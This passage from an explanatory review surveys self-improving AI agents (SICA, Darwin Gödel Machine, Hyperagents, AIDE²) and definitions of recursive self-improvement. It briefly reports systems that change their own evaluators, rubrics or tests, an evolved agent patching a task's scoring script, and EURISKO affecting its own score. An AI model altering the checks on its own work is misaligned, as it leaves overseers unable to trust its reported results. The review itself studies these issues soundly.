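4. The copy becomes the next agent to test.

The overall score for each problem is

U = 0.5s + 0.25(1 − c/10) + 0.25(1 − t/300).

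Here s is the result on the problem, from 0 to 1; c is the cost in dollars, up to 10; and t is the time in seconds, up to 300. Saving 60 seconds per problem therefore counts as much as solving another 10 per cent of the problems. An agent that runs out of time loses half its score.

The first SICA agent already had several sub-agents and an overseer, a separate language model that checked its work every 30 seconds and could stop the agent. But the agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, so one of its early changes was to give itself better editing tools. At iteration 9 it added a tool for finding where Python code is defined. The table shows some of the 15 iterations. SWE-bench Verified contains problems from real software projects, and LiveCodeBench resembles competitive programming. SICA used 50 questions from each.

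| Iteration | SWE-bench Verified | LiveCodeBench | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 65% | $1.91 |
| 4 | 38% | 54% | $2.70 |
| 9 | 47% | 61% | $2.03 |
| 13 | 27% | 61% | $1.66 |
| 14 | 53% | 67% | $2.20 |
| 15 | 51% | 71% | $1.70 |

With 50 questions, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 7 points, so some of the ups and downs are chance, but the rise from 17 per cent to about 50 is far too large to be chance alone. The same questions also guided the selection of agents, so part of the gain may not carry over to other questions. The run, which cost about $7,000, also can't show whether later agents were better at improving themselves. Testing that would require a parallel run in which the original agent makes all the changes.

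A second experiment, on mathematics and science questions, produced little improvement. The agent's reasoning sub-agent used o3-mini, an OpenAI model that scores 87 and 79 per cent on the two tests by itself. The whole agent averaged 76 per cent at the start, and in many runs the main agent just passed the question to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that some of the added "reasoning" components interrupted the model's own reasoning and made the results worse. A new scaffold helps most on tasks where the model lacks a good tool, and much less on tasks the model already does well by itself.

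### An archive with many lineages

SICA always builds on its best agent, so it never follows up a change that lowers the score now but could lead to a better agent later. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets any working agent have descendants. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, but it tests each change on a benchmark instead of proving that the change is beneficial.

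The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) starts with one agent in its archive. The agent has tools for running commands and editing files. In each iteration, the DGM picks a parent from the archive. A language model reads the parent's code and a record of its work on a benchmark task, then proposes one improvement. The parent makes that change to its own code. If the resulting child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its benchmark score.

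The prompt used to request the improvement is written by hand and never changes. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces it in full. The prompt gives the language model the benchmark's private tests, which the agent can't see while solving the task. The model must propose a plan that would help with any software project and phrase it as a request that a software engineer could carry out. The DGM can therefore get better at carrying out such requests, but it can't change how it produces them.

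*Hyperagents* also gives the formula for choosing parents in a later system, whose rule is similar to the DGM's. An agent with score α and n working children has the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − m))) · 1/(1 + n),

where m is the average score of the three best agents. An agent's chance of selection is its share of the total weight. For an archive of four agents, the rule might work out like this:

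| Agent | Score | Children so far | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 5 | 13% |
| B | 0.45 | 1 | 31% |
| C | 0.40 | 0 | 47% |
| D | 0.20 | 0 | 9% |

SICA's rule would always choose A if these were its overall scores. Here C is the most likely parent, because its score is fairly good and it has had no children yet, but even D has some chance of being chosen.

Over 80 iterations, the DGM raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, its score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had added better editing tools, ways of managing long contexts and a form of peer review to their own code.

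Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared the DGM with two reduced versions, and it beat both. In the first, the original agent made all the changes. The DGM's better result suggests that its later agents were better at editing agents; SICA lacked this comparison. In the second, each new agent replaced its predecessor, even if it was worse. This is a weak baseline because a single bad change can ruin the run. Comparing the DGM with a system that always returns to its best agent, as SICA does, would be a fairer test of the archive. SICA's gain on SWE-bench Verified was about as large as the DGM's, and both used versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although they started from different agents and used different selections of questions.

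Zhang, Hu and colleagues openly assume that an agent that scores higher on programming tasks is also better at reprogramming itself. The case for the DGM as a self-improving system depends on this assumption, which is plausible because both tasks are programming. The link is weaker in the Polyglot experiment, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet edited the agents while o3-mini solved the exercises. A change could help o3-mini with short exercises without helping Claude edit a large program.

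### Scoring an agent by its descendants

When a search builds new agents from earlier ones, the quality of an agent's descendants matters more than its benchmark score, which measures how well it solves problems now. Wenyi Wang and colleagues therefore designed the Huxley-Gödel Machine, named partly after the biologist Julian Huxley, who used the word "clade" for an ancestor and all its descendants. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the machine guides its search with clade-level metaproductivity, a measure that values an agent by the performance of its clade.

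For example, an archive might contain these two agents:

| | Own score | Scores of two children | Score of a grandchild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 0.50 | 0.48 and 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Agent Y | 0.40 | 0.45 and 0.52 | 0.60 |

By its own score, X is the better parent. But X's descendants are hardly any better than X, while Y's improve quickly and have already overtaken it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues use a related measure, the growth score, when they choose agents to reuse on new tasks:

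G = average of (αⱼ − α)·0.6ᵈ over all descendants j.

α is the agent's own score, αⱼ is the descendant's, and d is the number of generations between them. X has a growth score of −0.003 and Y has one of 0.058. The factor 0.6ᵈ reduces the credit for distant descendants, because the agents in between also contributed to their success.

Judging an agent by its descendants addresses a problem seen in Avida, where mutation rates stayed too low because selection removed high rates long before their benefits appeared. But a new agent has no descendants, so the search has to use evaluations on creating some before it can judge the agent. A few children also give a noisy estimate, especially when each child's score comes from a small number of tasks. The measure also depends on the benchmark as much as the agent's own score does, so descendants that improve on the wrong thing still count in the agent's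 favour.

### Hyperagents: a meta agent that can rewrite itself

The DGM assumes that an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at editing its own code, which does not hold outside programming. In an example from *Hyperagents*, an agent that learns to write better poetry does not get better at editing its own code. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, therefore split the two skills between two parts of a single Python program, called a hyperagent, and let both parts change. The task agent solves the problems, and the meta agent edits the whole program, including itself.

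Both parts start almost empty. The task agent sends the problem to a language model once and returns the reply. The meta agent can run commands and edit files, and it receives the location of earlier test results and the number of iterations left. Its only instruction is to modify any part of the code. The system drops the DGM's hand-written step for choosing what to improve, so the meta agent has to develop its own method.

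The rest of the system resembles the DGM. It keeps an archive and chooses parents with the formula above. A hyperagent can change its prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the number of times it calls the language model. It can't change the language model, the tasks, the evaluator, the number of iterations or, in the main experiments, the way the system chooses parents. Each iteration also has a time limit.

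On Polyglot, the system did about as well as the DGM. With the same models and 80 iterations, its median score over five runs rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The main experiment covered two other tasks at once. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robot reward design, it writes a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The robot has to walk forward during the search, but in the final test it has to raise its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping.

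The table shows median test scores from five runs of 100 iterations, with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The last row shows hand-designed solutions, which did not evolve.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Hyperagents, meta agent fixed | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
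| DGM adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hand-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

### What a score of zero means

Scores for judging papers rose from 0.0 to 0.710, but some of the early progress came from learning to format answers correctly. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues point out that the initial agent scored zero because its answers were not in the format the evaluator required. Random decisions to accept or reject should be right about half the time, and one later agent that accepted 99 per cent of papers scored 49 per cent. The useful part of the gain is therefore about 21 points, not 71.

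The hand-designed reviewer's score of 0.630 is a better point of comparison. The hyperagents' median is 8 points higher, but its confidence interval includes 0.630. With only 100 test papers, a score of 71 per cent also has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

The fixed meta agent's median of 0.0 means that in at least three of five runs, 100 iterations of editing did not produce an agent that answered in the right format. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did the editing and could surely have fixed such a problem if the scaffold had directed it to the cause, so the original meta agent was evidently very poor. Letting the meta agent change made a large difference, but the result shows that self-modification can repair a deliberately bare meta agent, which is easier than improving a good one.

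Comparing the hyperagents with the hand-adapted DGM comes closer to that harder test. The adapted DGM uses a fixed prompt that instructs a language model to study the agent's record, list possible improvements and choose one. It scored 0.590 on paper review and 0.348 on robot rewards. The hyperagents' medians were higher on both, but neither difference was statistically significant. The hyperagents' result still has practical value because nobody had to write a new prompt for each task.

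The code the hyperagents wrote for themselves suggests what improved. In paper review, they first told the model to be rigorous and later used checklists with explicit grounds for rejection. They also built tools for their own development, including one that recorded every generation's scores and calculated their trend, and another that stored notes for later generations. According to these notes, generation 55 had the best accuracy, 63 per cent, but rejected too many good papers. A correction then went too far, and generation 66 accepted 94 per cent of papers and was right only 52 per cent of the time. The next step was to restore firm criteria for rejection.

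The hyperagents kept such records without being told to, but record-keeping and error analysis are ordinary practice in software development, and the language model's training data certainly included examples of both. As with EvoX's strategies, the search may have mainly brought out methods the model had already learned.

### Improvement@50 and the transfer test

Better task scores don't prove that the meta agent got better at making improvements. To measure this directly, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues defined improvement@k, or imp@k. A meta agent M starts with a task agent A and produces up to k new ones, while M itself stays fixed. The measure is

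imp@k = (test score of the best new agent) − (test score of A),

where a separate set of validation tasks determines which new agent is best. If A scores 0.20 and the best of 50 new agents scores 0.55, imp@50 is 0.35.

The researchers then moved meta agents to a task the agents had never worked on, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems as correct, almost correct, partly correct or incorrect. They took the hyperagent with the highest growth score from each of the five runs on papers and robots. To find out which part mattered, they also transferred the task agent and the meta agent separately, undoing all the changes evolution had made to the other part.

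| Transferred from earlier runs | imp@50 in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 0.13 | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.100 |
| Meta agent only | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.630 |

The transfer result is the strongest evidence in the paper. All ten runs with a transferred meta agent gained at least 0.54, and only one of the ten other runs did. The meta agents had learned something useful for a task quite unlike the ones they came from. Agents from the hand-adapted DGM did not transfer in this way, and their median imp@50 was 0.0.

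The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the starting agents again scored zero for not returning grades in the required format. Choosing among the four grades at random would score 0.25 on average, so a meta agent could get a good part of its 0.63 just by fixing the output format. Starting from an agent that already returned valid but mediocre grades would give a much better measure of the ability to improve.

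The comparison is also based on the number of iterations rather than the amount of computation. An evolved meta agent may call the language model more often in each iteration than the original one, up to the time limit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing methods at equal computation. Until someone does, it remains possible that part of the advantage comes from using more computation in each iteration.

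### Whether the gains compound

A meta agent that improves itself should, in principle, produce larger gains over time. To check for this, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran the full system on mathematics grading for 200 iterations, letting the meta agent change. Runs that started from transferred hyperagents reached a median of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for runs that started from the initial agent.

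The difference is not significant, but with only five runs of each kind, a small real advantage could easily go undetected, so the result does not show that transfer is useless in the long run. Runs with transfer improved faster, but the runs from scratch had nearly caught up by the end. Transferred meta agents had also reached 0.630 after 50 iterations without modifying themselves. Four times as many iterations, with self-modification, raised the median by only 0.010.

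One explanation is that the meta agents had stopped getting better. Another is that the task left little room for improvement, since a grader designed by experts scored 0.670 on the same test. Starting from that grader and a transferred meta agent, the system reached 0.700. On the full benchmark, the new grader raised accuracy from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent, mainly by recognising more of the almost correct and partly correct solutions. This gain may be slightly overstated, because the full benchmark includes the problems used in the search.

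A more direct test would take meta agents from different stages of one long run and measure their imp@50 on new tasks. A steady rise would show continuing self-improvement, and a rise that got steeper would show acceleration. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues claim neither, writing that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement and that progress levels off within a few hundred iterations.

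They suggest that the fixed tasks and evaluator may be responsible. *Who evaluates the evaluator* (University of Cambridge, 2026) similarly describes long searches that stalled under a fixed evaluation procedure. The frozen language model is another likely limit. *SIA-W* presents a system that first improves an agent's scaffold and then trains the model's weights on feedback from the task. On a legal classification test, this scored 16 percentage points higher than improving the scaffold alone.

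### Letting the agents choose the parents

An appendix to *Hyperagents* describes a preliminary experiment in which the newest hyperagent in the archive could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which began as a random draw. The table shows average test scores on paper review and robot rewards, again as medians of five runs.

| How the system chose parents | Score |
|---|---|
| At random throughout | 0.428 |
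| By a rule that the agents could rewrite | 0.491 |
| By the hand-written formula | 0.532 |

None of these differences is significant, but the order is what one would expect if the agents had found a decent rule that was worse than the researchers' own.

In every run, the hyperagents soon replaced the random draw with a version of the upper confidence bound, a standard method for dividing effort between options that have done well and options that few have tried. It adds a bonus to each agent's score:

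bonus = w·√(ln(N + 1)/(n + 1)).

N is the number of children in the whole archive, n is the number this agent has had, and w sets the weight given to exploration. With N = 20 and w = 0.2, an agent with no children gets a bonus of 0.35, and one with five children gets 0.14. The agent with no children can therefore be chosen ahead of the other even if its score is 0.2 lower.

Later versions added bonuses for diversity and for recent agents, and some increased w by 40 per cent when the scores in the archive became too similar. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues think this complexity did more harm than good, because the rules became sensitive to their settings. The value of a change to the selection rule also becomes clear only over many later iterations, so a run of 100 iterations gives few chances to tell a good rule from a lucky one.

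### AIDE²: eight days against two years

The company Weco makes AIDE, an agent for machine-learning engineering. According to a profile by the conference organiser AI Engineer, AIDE treats a task as a tree of candidate programs, tests them and refines the promising ones. In July 2026, Weco reported that a second agent had rewritten AIDE and made it better than the version the company's engineers had tuned for two years. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a summary of these self-reported results by a firm that builds agent systems, mentions no independent replication.

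AIDE² has two loops. In the inner loop, a version of AIDE works on tasks such as training models and designing algorithms, using the small model Gemini 3 Flash. In the outer loop, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 rewrites AIDE's code, including its search strategy, its prompts and the checks on its output. The system tests each new version on a fixed dollar budget and keeps it only if it beats the best so far. The inner agent gets one set of scores while it works, and the outer loop selects versions by another, hidden set, which makes it harder for a version to win by gaming the visible scores.

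The outer loop ran for 100 steps over eight days. About 90 per cent of its proposals failed to beat the current best, and seven each set a new best. Two of these versions, AIDE47 and AIDE85, stood out. AIDE85 used a new strategy that works on one promising family of programs until progress stalls and then branches off. It also cut its prompts to a sixteenth of their former length, which let it run more search steps.

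Weco tested both versions on three benchmarks that the outer loop had not used. According to Noqta, they beat the starting agent and the human-tuned one on all three:

- MLE-Bench Lite, which consists of machine-learning tasks. AIDE47 gained 0.053 (p = 0.0024) and AIDE85 gained 0.042 (p = 0.0041), though Noqta does not specify over which of the two older agents.
- ALE-Bench Lite, a set of competitive programming problems with hidden test cases.
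- WeatherBench 2, on weather forecasting, which is unlike anything in the search.

This comparison is more demanding than those for SICA or the DGM because it used new tasks and fixed budgets, and because it tested the evolved agent against a seriously developed product rather than a bare starting agent. But comparing eight days with two years exaggerates the difference. The outer loop started from a version of AIDE, so it inherited the Weco engineers' basic design. It also did not have to produce code that people could maintain. Noqta reports that the evolved agent is complex, contains code that does nothing, and is harder to adapt than the human-tuned one.

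During the eight days, AIDE² improved the agent that solves tasks, but the agent that made the changes stayed as people had set it up. In this respect AIDE² is closer to ADAS than to Hyperagents. Weco therefore ran a further test with AIDE47 as the improver in the outer loop. Progress levelled off after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the agents AIDE47 produced were not significantly better in the end.

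This one comparison suggests that AIDE47 was a faster improver, but Weco has not shown, and does not claim, that it could get any further. On the company's own scale, AIDE² reached the level at which a system makes real and lasting gains, but not the next level, at which the improved agent becomes a better improver than its predecessor. Weco also has not shown that an improver of this kind can build an even better one.

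## Which of these systems count as self-improving

Weco calls AIDE² recursive self-improvement, although the agent that rewrote AIDE stayed the same throughout the main run. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the term for a loop that rewrites a research agent's code, where each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. Every evolutionary algorithm builds on accepted candidates, but the candidates in AIDE² are research agents, built much like the agent that edits them. Some other definitions are stricter, and some are looser.

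### Definitions from 1965 to 2015

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His definition sets a level of ability and does not require the machine to edit its own code. None of the systems described so far comes near that level.

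Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "seed AI" for a system that can improve its own intelligence by changing its architecture as well as by learning. He uses "non-recursive optimization" for systems that fall short of this, in which one part optimises a different part (Yampolskiy, 2015, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*). Grefenstette's meta-genetic algorithm and the main run of AIDE² both fit that description.

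Yampolskiy distinguishes three levels. Self-modification changes code without making it better, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to escape detection. Self-improvement makes software better at its task, and his examples include genetic algorithms and genetic programming. He expects its gains to shrink quickly once the easy ones are gone. Recursive self-improvement requires a system to get better at improving itself, to replace its whole approach more than once, and to keep making significant gains. Buying more memory does not count, but inventing a faster kind of memory would. In 2015 he knew of no working example of recursive self-improvement.

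The top level combines several requirements, and a system could meet some but not others. For example, it could get better at improving itself while its gains shrink, perhaps because the remaining problems are harder. Yampolskiy's definition would exclude such a system.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical design that makes the idea of self-improvement exact. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives it two pieces of software to start with: a problem solver, which may be a poor one, and a proof searcher. The searcher contains axioms that describe the hardware, the initial software (including the searcher), the environment as far as anyone knows it, and a utility function. A typical utility function is the total reward that the machine can expect between the present time t and the end of its life at time T:

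u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)].

The searcher generates possible rewrites, each paired with a proof, and looks for a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the software as it is. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which can replace any of the software, including the searcher.

If a Gödel machine leaves its software as it is, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite. If a rewrite has an expected reward of 105 but further searching has an expected reward of 110, the machine cannot prove that it should make the change now. Schmidhuber shows that every rewrite it does make is therefore the best available, given its axioms and resources.

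The requirement for proof also limits the machine. Whatever axioms it uses, some true statements cannot be proved from them, and many proofs take too long to find. Schmidhuber notes that some environments and utility functions would prevent the machine from ever proving that a rewrite is useful, in which case it would never change itself. The design guarantees that each change is an improvement, but not that changes will happen or that later gains will be larger.

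### Definitions from 2026

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) divides the field by whether the evaluator stays fixed. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or the improvement mechanism, and has no fixed external reference. The paper places nearly all of the 1,250 papers it covers in the first group, but this is a rough estimate because they were sorted mainly with keyword rules. Hyperagents fits neither group neatly, because its meta agent rewrites the improvement mechanism while the evaluator stays fixed.

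*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) draws another distinction, between structural and effective recursion, which does not depend on whether the evaluator is fixed. Recursion is structural if an inherited change controls a later round of improvement, even if the change makes nothing better. It is effective if that change also leads to better successors under comparable budgets and independent assessment.

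Weco's scale makes a similar distinction, and AIDE² reached its first level but not its second. According to Noqta, Level 1, "Net Positive", requires a sustained series of improvements that also help on new tasks, measured against a fair human baseline and on a fixed budget. Level 2, "Ignition", requires a better improver. The scale is useful because each level has a test that a system can fail. But Level 1 already counts as recursive self-improvement on this scale, even though a system can reach it with an improver that never changes. Most people would expect the term to mean something closer to Level 2.

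### Whether a self-adapting step size counts

Self-adaptation is structurally recursive because each candidate inherits a step size σ that controls how the search makes the next generation. The step size evolves as part of the candidate, so "self" is a fair description.

Self-adaptation only moves a number up or down by a rule that its designers chose, which is the usual objection to calling it self-improvement. But designers also chose the top-level rules of every other system described here, including the Gödel machine's axioms and its first proof searcher. A better objection is that the rule cannot produce a new kind of search. No value of σ turns a normally distributed mutation into recombination, whereas an agent that edits program code can write a new search method. A definition that requires only a change in how later candidates arise would also include the one-fifth success rule,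 which is little more than a counter and a multiplication, so meeting that definition reveals very little about a system.

Swapping the step sizes used at two points in a run gives a clearer answer. On the 100-dimensional sphere with one parent and one child, the best step size σ is about 0.12 at a distance of 10 from the optimum and 0.012 at a distance of 1, so a search that has adapted well at both points would use roughly these values.

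| Distance from the optimum | With the earlier step size, 0.12 | With the later step size, 0.012 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | halves the distance in about 340 generations | about 1,500 generations |
| 1 | almost never improves | about 340 generations |

These figures assume that the step size σ then shrinks in proportion to the distance. The later step size is far better than the earlier one at a distance of 1, but much worse at a distance of 10. The search has therefore adjusted to its current position without getting better at searching in general.

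The covariance matrix in CMA-ES transfers somewhat better. The function x₁² + 10,000x₂² has the same curvature everywhere, so a matrix learned in one place would help from any starting point. The same matrix would hurt the search on a function with the two scales reversed. The evolved meta agents in Hyperagents, by contrast, helped on a task quite unlike the ones they evolved on.

Self-adaptation counts as self-improvement in Yampolskiy's weaker sense. Calling it recursively self-improving AI would be misleading, because the search parameters it evolves are useful only near the part of the search space where they evolved.

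### Whether a fixed evaluator rules a system out

Almost all of these systems have an evaluator that they cannot change. If optimising only for a target that people set disqualified a system as self-improving, it would also disqualify the Gödel machine, which starts with a utility function that its designer supplies. The machine could replace the code that stores this function, but only after proving that the replacement increases utility as the old function measures it.

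Yampolskiy likewise treats it as an open question whether a recursively self-improving system must keep some parts unchanged, such as its goals and the module that verifies changes. He sees a good reason to keep the goals fixed, so that later versions still work on the same problem. A fixed evaluator is therefore compatible with recursive self-improvement, but it excludes a system from the open-ended kind that Chen, Wang and Qu describe.

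What the evaluator measures matters more. The Gödel machine's utility function covers the rest of its life, so a rewrite gets credit for the later rewrites it makes possible. A benchmark measures only what an agent can do now. Suppose a change lowers the score by 2 points now but would allow a gain of 10 points in the next round. The Gödel machine would make the change if it could prove this. AIDE² would reject it, because a new version has to beat the best score so far. A percentage score also cannot rise above 100, however good the improver becomes.

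A system that can change its own evaluator can raise its score without improving. If an agent's score rises from 60 to 70 after it rewrites the marking scheme, the agent may have improved or the new scheme may be easier to score well on. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 14 of them, the system changed its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and 8 of those 14 studies reported no fixed external reference to check the changes against.

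An evaluator may also be less fixed than its designers intended. One of AIDE²'s tasks had a scoring script that failed on every test case if a single case failed. According to Srikanth and colleagues, AIDE85 included a small patch that prevented this. The patch repaired a real fault, and the researchers point out that the system did not exploit it, but code that AIDE² evolved had still changed how one of its tasks was scored.

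### Improvement and acceleration

A simple model separates a system that improves itself from one that improves itself faster and faster. Suppose the first round of improvement gains 10 points and every later gain is r times the one before. After n rounds the total is

10 + 10r + 10r² + … + 10rⁿ⁻¹ = 10(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r), if r is not 1.

When r is below 1, the total approaches 10/(1 − r).

| Ratio r | Total after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Limit |
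|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 34 | 45 | 50 |
| 1 | 50 | 100 | none |
| 1.2 | 74 | 260 | none |

When r, the ratio of each gain to the one before, is 1, progress is steady and unlimited. The gains grow only when r is above 1. Yampolskiy gives an example with a very low ratio, in which a program that optimises other programs for speed is applied to itself. The first pass might make it 20 per cent faster and the second 3 per cent, after which the gains soon fall to zero. The ratio is 0.15, which limits the total gain to about 24 per cent.

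Chalmers's argument for superintelligence assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next generation. If design ability rises more slowly, the ratio r can fall below 1, and the series may level off before it reaches anything remarkable.

The ratio r depends on how much better the improver gets and how much harder further improvement becomes. Suppose the improver becomes 10 per cent more effective each round, but a given improver gains 30 per cent less each time because the easy changes are gone. Then r is 1.1 × 0.7, or 0.77, and the total approaches 43 points. If the improver never changed, r would be 0.7 and the total would approach 33. The improver's progress adds 10 points to the total, but each gain is still smaller than the last. The gains would grow only if the improver became more than 43 per cent more effective every round.

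The trend in gains therefore doesn't prove whether the improver itself is getting better. Gains can shrink while the improver is still improving, and even a fixed improver can speed up for a while if it reaches a version of the system that is easier to improve.

In a real system, r would not stay constant, and a few rounds are weak evidence of its long-run value. Progress can also speed up over time when r is 1 if the rounds get shorter, for example if each round gains 10 points but takes 10 per cent less time than the last.

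### Testing the improver instead of the result

In an ordinary run, the early improver works on the early system and the late improver on the late one, so we can't see how the late improver would have done at the start. Chen, Zhu and Zheng give a small example of how this can mislead. Two versions of a system both score zero, but any improver raises the first version's score by 0.1 on average and the second's by 0.8. If a run pairs an early improver with the first version and a later improver with the second, the later one appears better by 0.7, although the two are equally good. More data from such runs would not reveal the mistake.

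The remedy is what they call a swap test:

1. Take an improver from early in a run and another from later on.
2. Give both the same starting system, language model and budget.
3. Let each produce a new system.
4. Score the new systems on tasks that played no part in selecting anything, with a grader that does not share the errors of the one used in development.
5. Repeat the whole comparison several times, because search and scoring both involve chance.

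To compare an earlier improver with a later one, researchers have to decide which parts belong to the improver. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of work on robots, includes the code that updates the learner, its settings and any memory about how to improve. The learner starts with the same policy and memory under both improvers, because the later one would have an advantage if it also brought useful solutions with it.

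Passing the test once shows that a later improver is better from that starting point. Showing acceleration requires comparing improvers from several rounds. If improvers from rounds 0, 10, 20 and 30 gained 5, 7, 8 and 8.5 points from the same starting point, they would be getting better, but by a smaller amount each time. Gains of 5, 7, 10 and 15 would show acceleration. Because all four improvers started from the same point, the larger gains could not be due to the system becoming easier to improve.

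*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) also requires the improver to help produce its own next improvement. To test this, researchers would have the improver revise itself twice from the same new experience, once using the knowledge it has acquired and once with that knowledge frozen. The revision that uses the knowledge must outperform both the other revision and the improver as it was before revising itself. This is stricter than Weco's Level 2, because an improver that gets better at improving other agents might not get better at revising itself.

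### How often anyone has run the test

Of the 90 studies that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined, 26 claim a better improver. Only 4 of those ran a swap test, which compares the later improver with an earlier one, on equal budgets. In one, a system called MetaRSI gained 7.2 points with its updated improver and 4.9 with the original. Results were mixed for STOP, a program that improves other programs and was applied to its own code. The other two tests favoured the later improver. Three more studies started the improvers from the same point but did not state that the budgets were equal. One of these tested meta agents from rounds 0 to 4 on the same initial task agent. The counts cover only papers that use the term recursive self-improvement or a close variant in the title or abstract, so they may miss relevant work under other names.

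Seven studies compared a full run in which the improver could change with one in which it was fixed. This shows whether letting it change was worthwhile, but not whether the later improver was better than the earlier one from the same starting point. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, gives a small example of how such a comparison can make a system look better than it is. Programs had to learn a hidden rule by asking a teacher 12 questions. They were scored on the share of answers they could already determine with certainty, averaged over the time before they finished. After the most common inputs changed, a program that kept revising how it chose questions averaged 50 per cent, and a frozen one averaged 9 per cent. But a program that restarted its revisions each time reached 45 per cent, so little of the gain depended on inheriting earlier revisions.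 A simple method that chose the best question for the current sample did better than all three and used less computation.

The number of accepted changes is even weaker evidence, because useless changes can be accepted when they get lucky scores. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate that a system that tries 99 useless changes will still accept 4.2 of them on average if the scoring errors are independent. AIDE²'s main run accepted seven of its 99 proposals, and two further runs accepted two and four, for an average of 4.3 across the three runs. The number of accepted rewrites is therefore almost useless for judging whether they helped. AIDE²'s results on benchmarks not used for selection are much better evidence.

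Weco's own ignition test properly tested AIDE47 as an improver by swapping it in for the human-engineered agent that had produced it. Both improvers started from the same inner agent, and each had three runs of 50 steps. The final scores averaged 0.780 with AIDE47 and 0.782 with the human-engineered agent. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive, including AIDE47's apparent advantage in speed. They say that enough further runs to settle the matter would cost too much.

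Chen, Zhu and Zheng do not count the transfer experiment in Hyperagents as a swap test, because the task agent was transferred along with the meta agent. That criticism is fair for the runs that transferred both, but it does not apply to the runs that transferred only the meta agent, which gained almost exactly as much. Those runs had the common starting point that the test requires, but their computation was not matched.

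### The systems compared

The table applies the four opening questions to the main systems. The third column covers what each system learned about searching rather than the solutions it found.

| System | What could change | Kept for later runs? | Did a better search help to improve the search? | Could it affect its own score? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy, 1965 | solution only | no | no | no |
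| Self-adaptation, 1974 | solution and step sizes | no | no | no |
| EURISKO, 1976–1983 | concepts and heuristics | yes | possibly, but nobody measured it | yes, until Lenat protected part of the code |
| Meta-genetic algorithm, 1986 | settings of the inner search | yes | no | no |
| CMA-ES, 2001 | step size and covariance matrix | normally no | only by providing better data | no |
| Gödel machine, 2003 (theory) | all software | one continuous run | yes, where it can prove a benefit | only with a proof under the current utility function |
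| AutoDoG, 2016 | solution and method of reproduction | no | possible but not shown | no |
| Population-based training, 2017 | weights and training settings | schedules can be reused | no | no |
| Self-trained evolution strategy, 2022 | update rule | yes | it took part in its own training | no |
| Promptbreeder, 2023 | task and mutation prompts | not tested | no, a fixed instruction rewrote the mutation prompts | no |
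| SICA, 2025 | the agent's code | yes | not tested | no |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, 2025 | the agent's code | yes | probably, since a fixed improver did worse | no |
| EvoX, 2026 | search strategy | no | no | no |
| Hyperagents, 2026 | task agent and meta agent | yes | yes, on one new task | no |
| AIDE², 2026 | the inner agent's code | yes | inconclusive | slightly, by patching a scoring script |

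The fourth column is the best basis for calling a system recursively self-improving, because it distinguishes getting better at making improvements from producing a better product. Hyperagents has the strongest claim by that standard, although its meta agents started out so bare that almost any competent change would have helped. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a weaker claim because its comparison used whole runs instead of a common starting point. EURISKO had the right structure about forty years earlier, with heuristics that could rewrite heuristics, but Lenat intervened so regularly that we can't tell how much the program improved by itself.

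## How far this is from the self-modification that worries safety researchers

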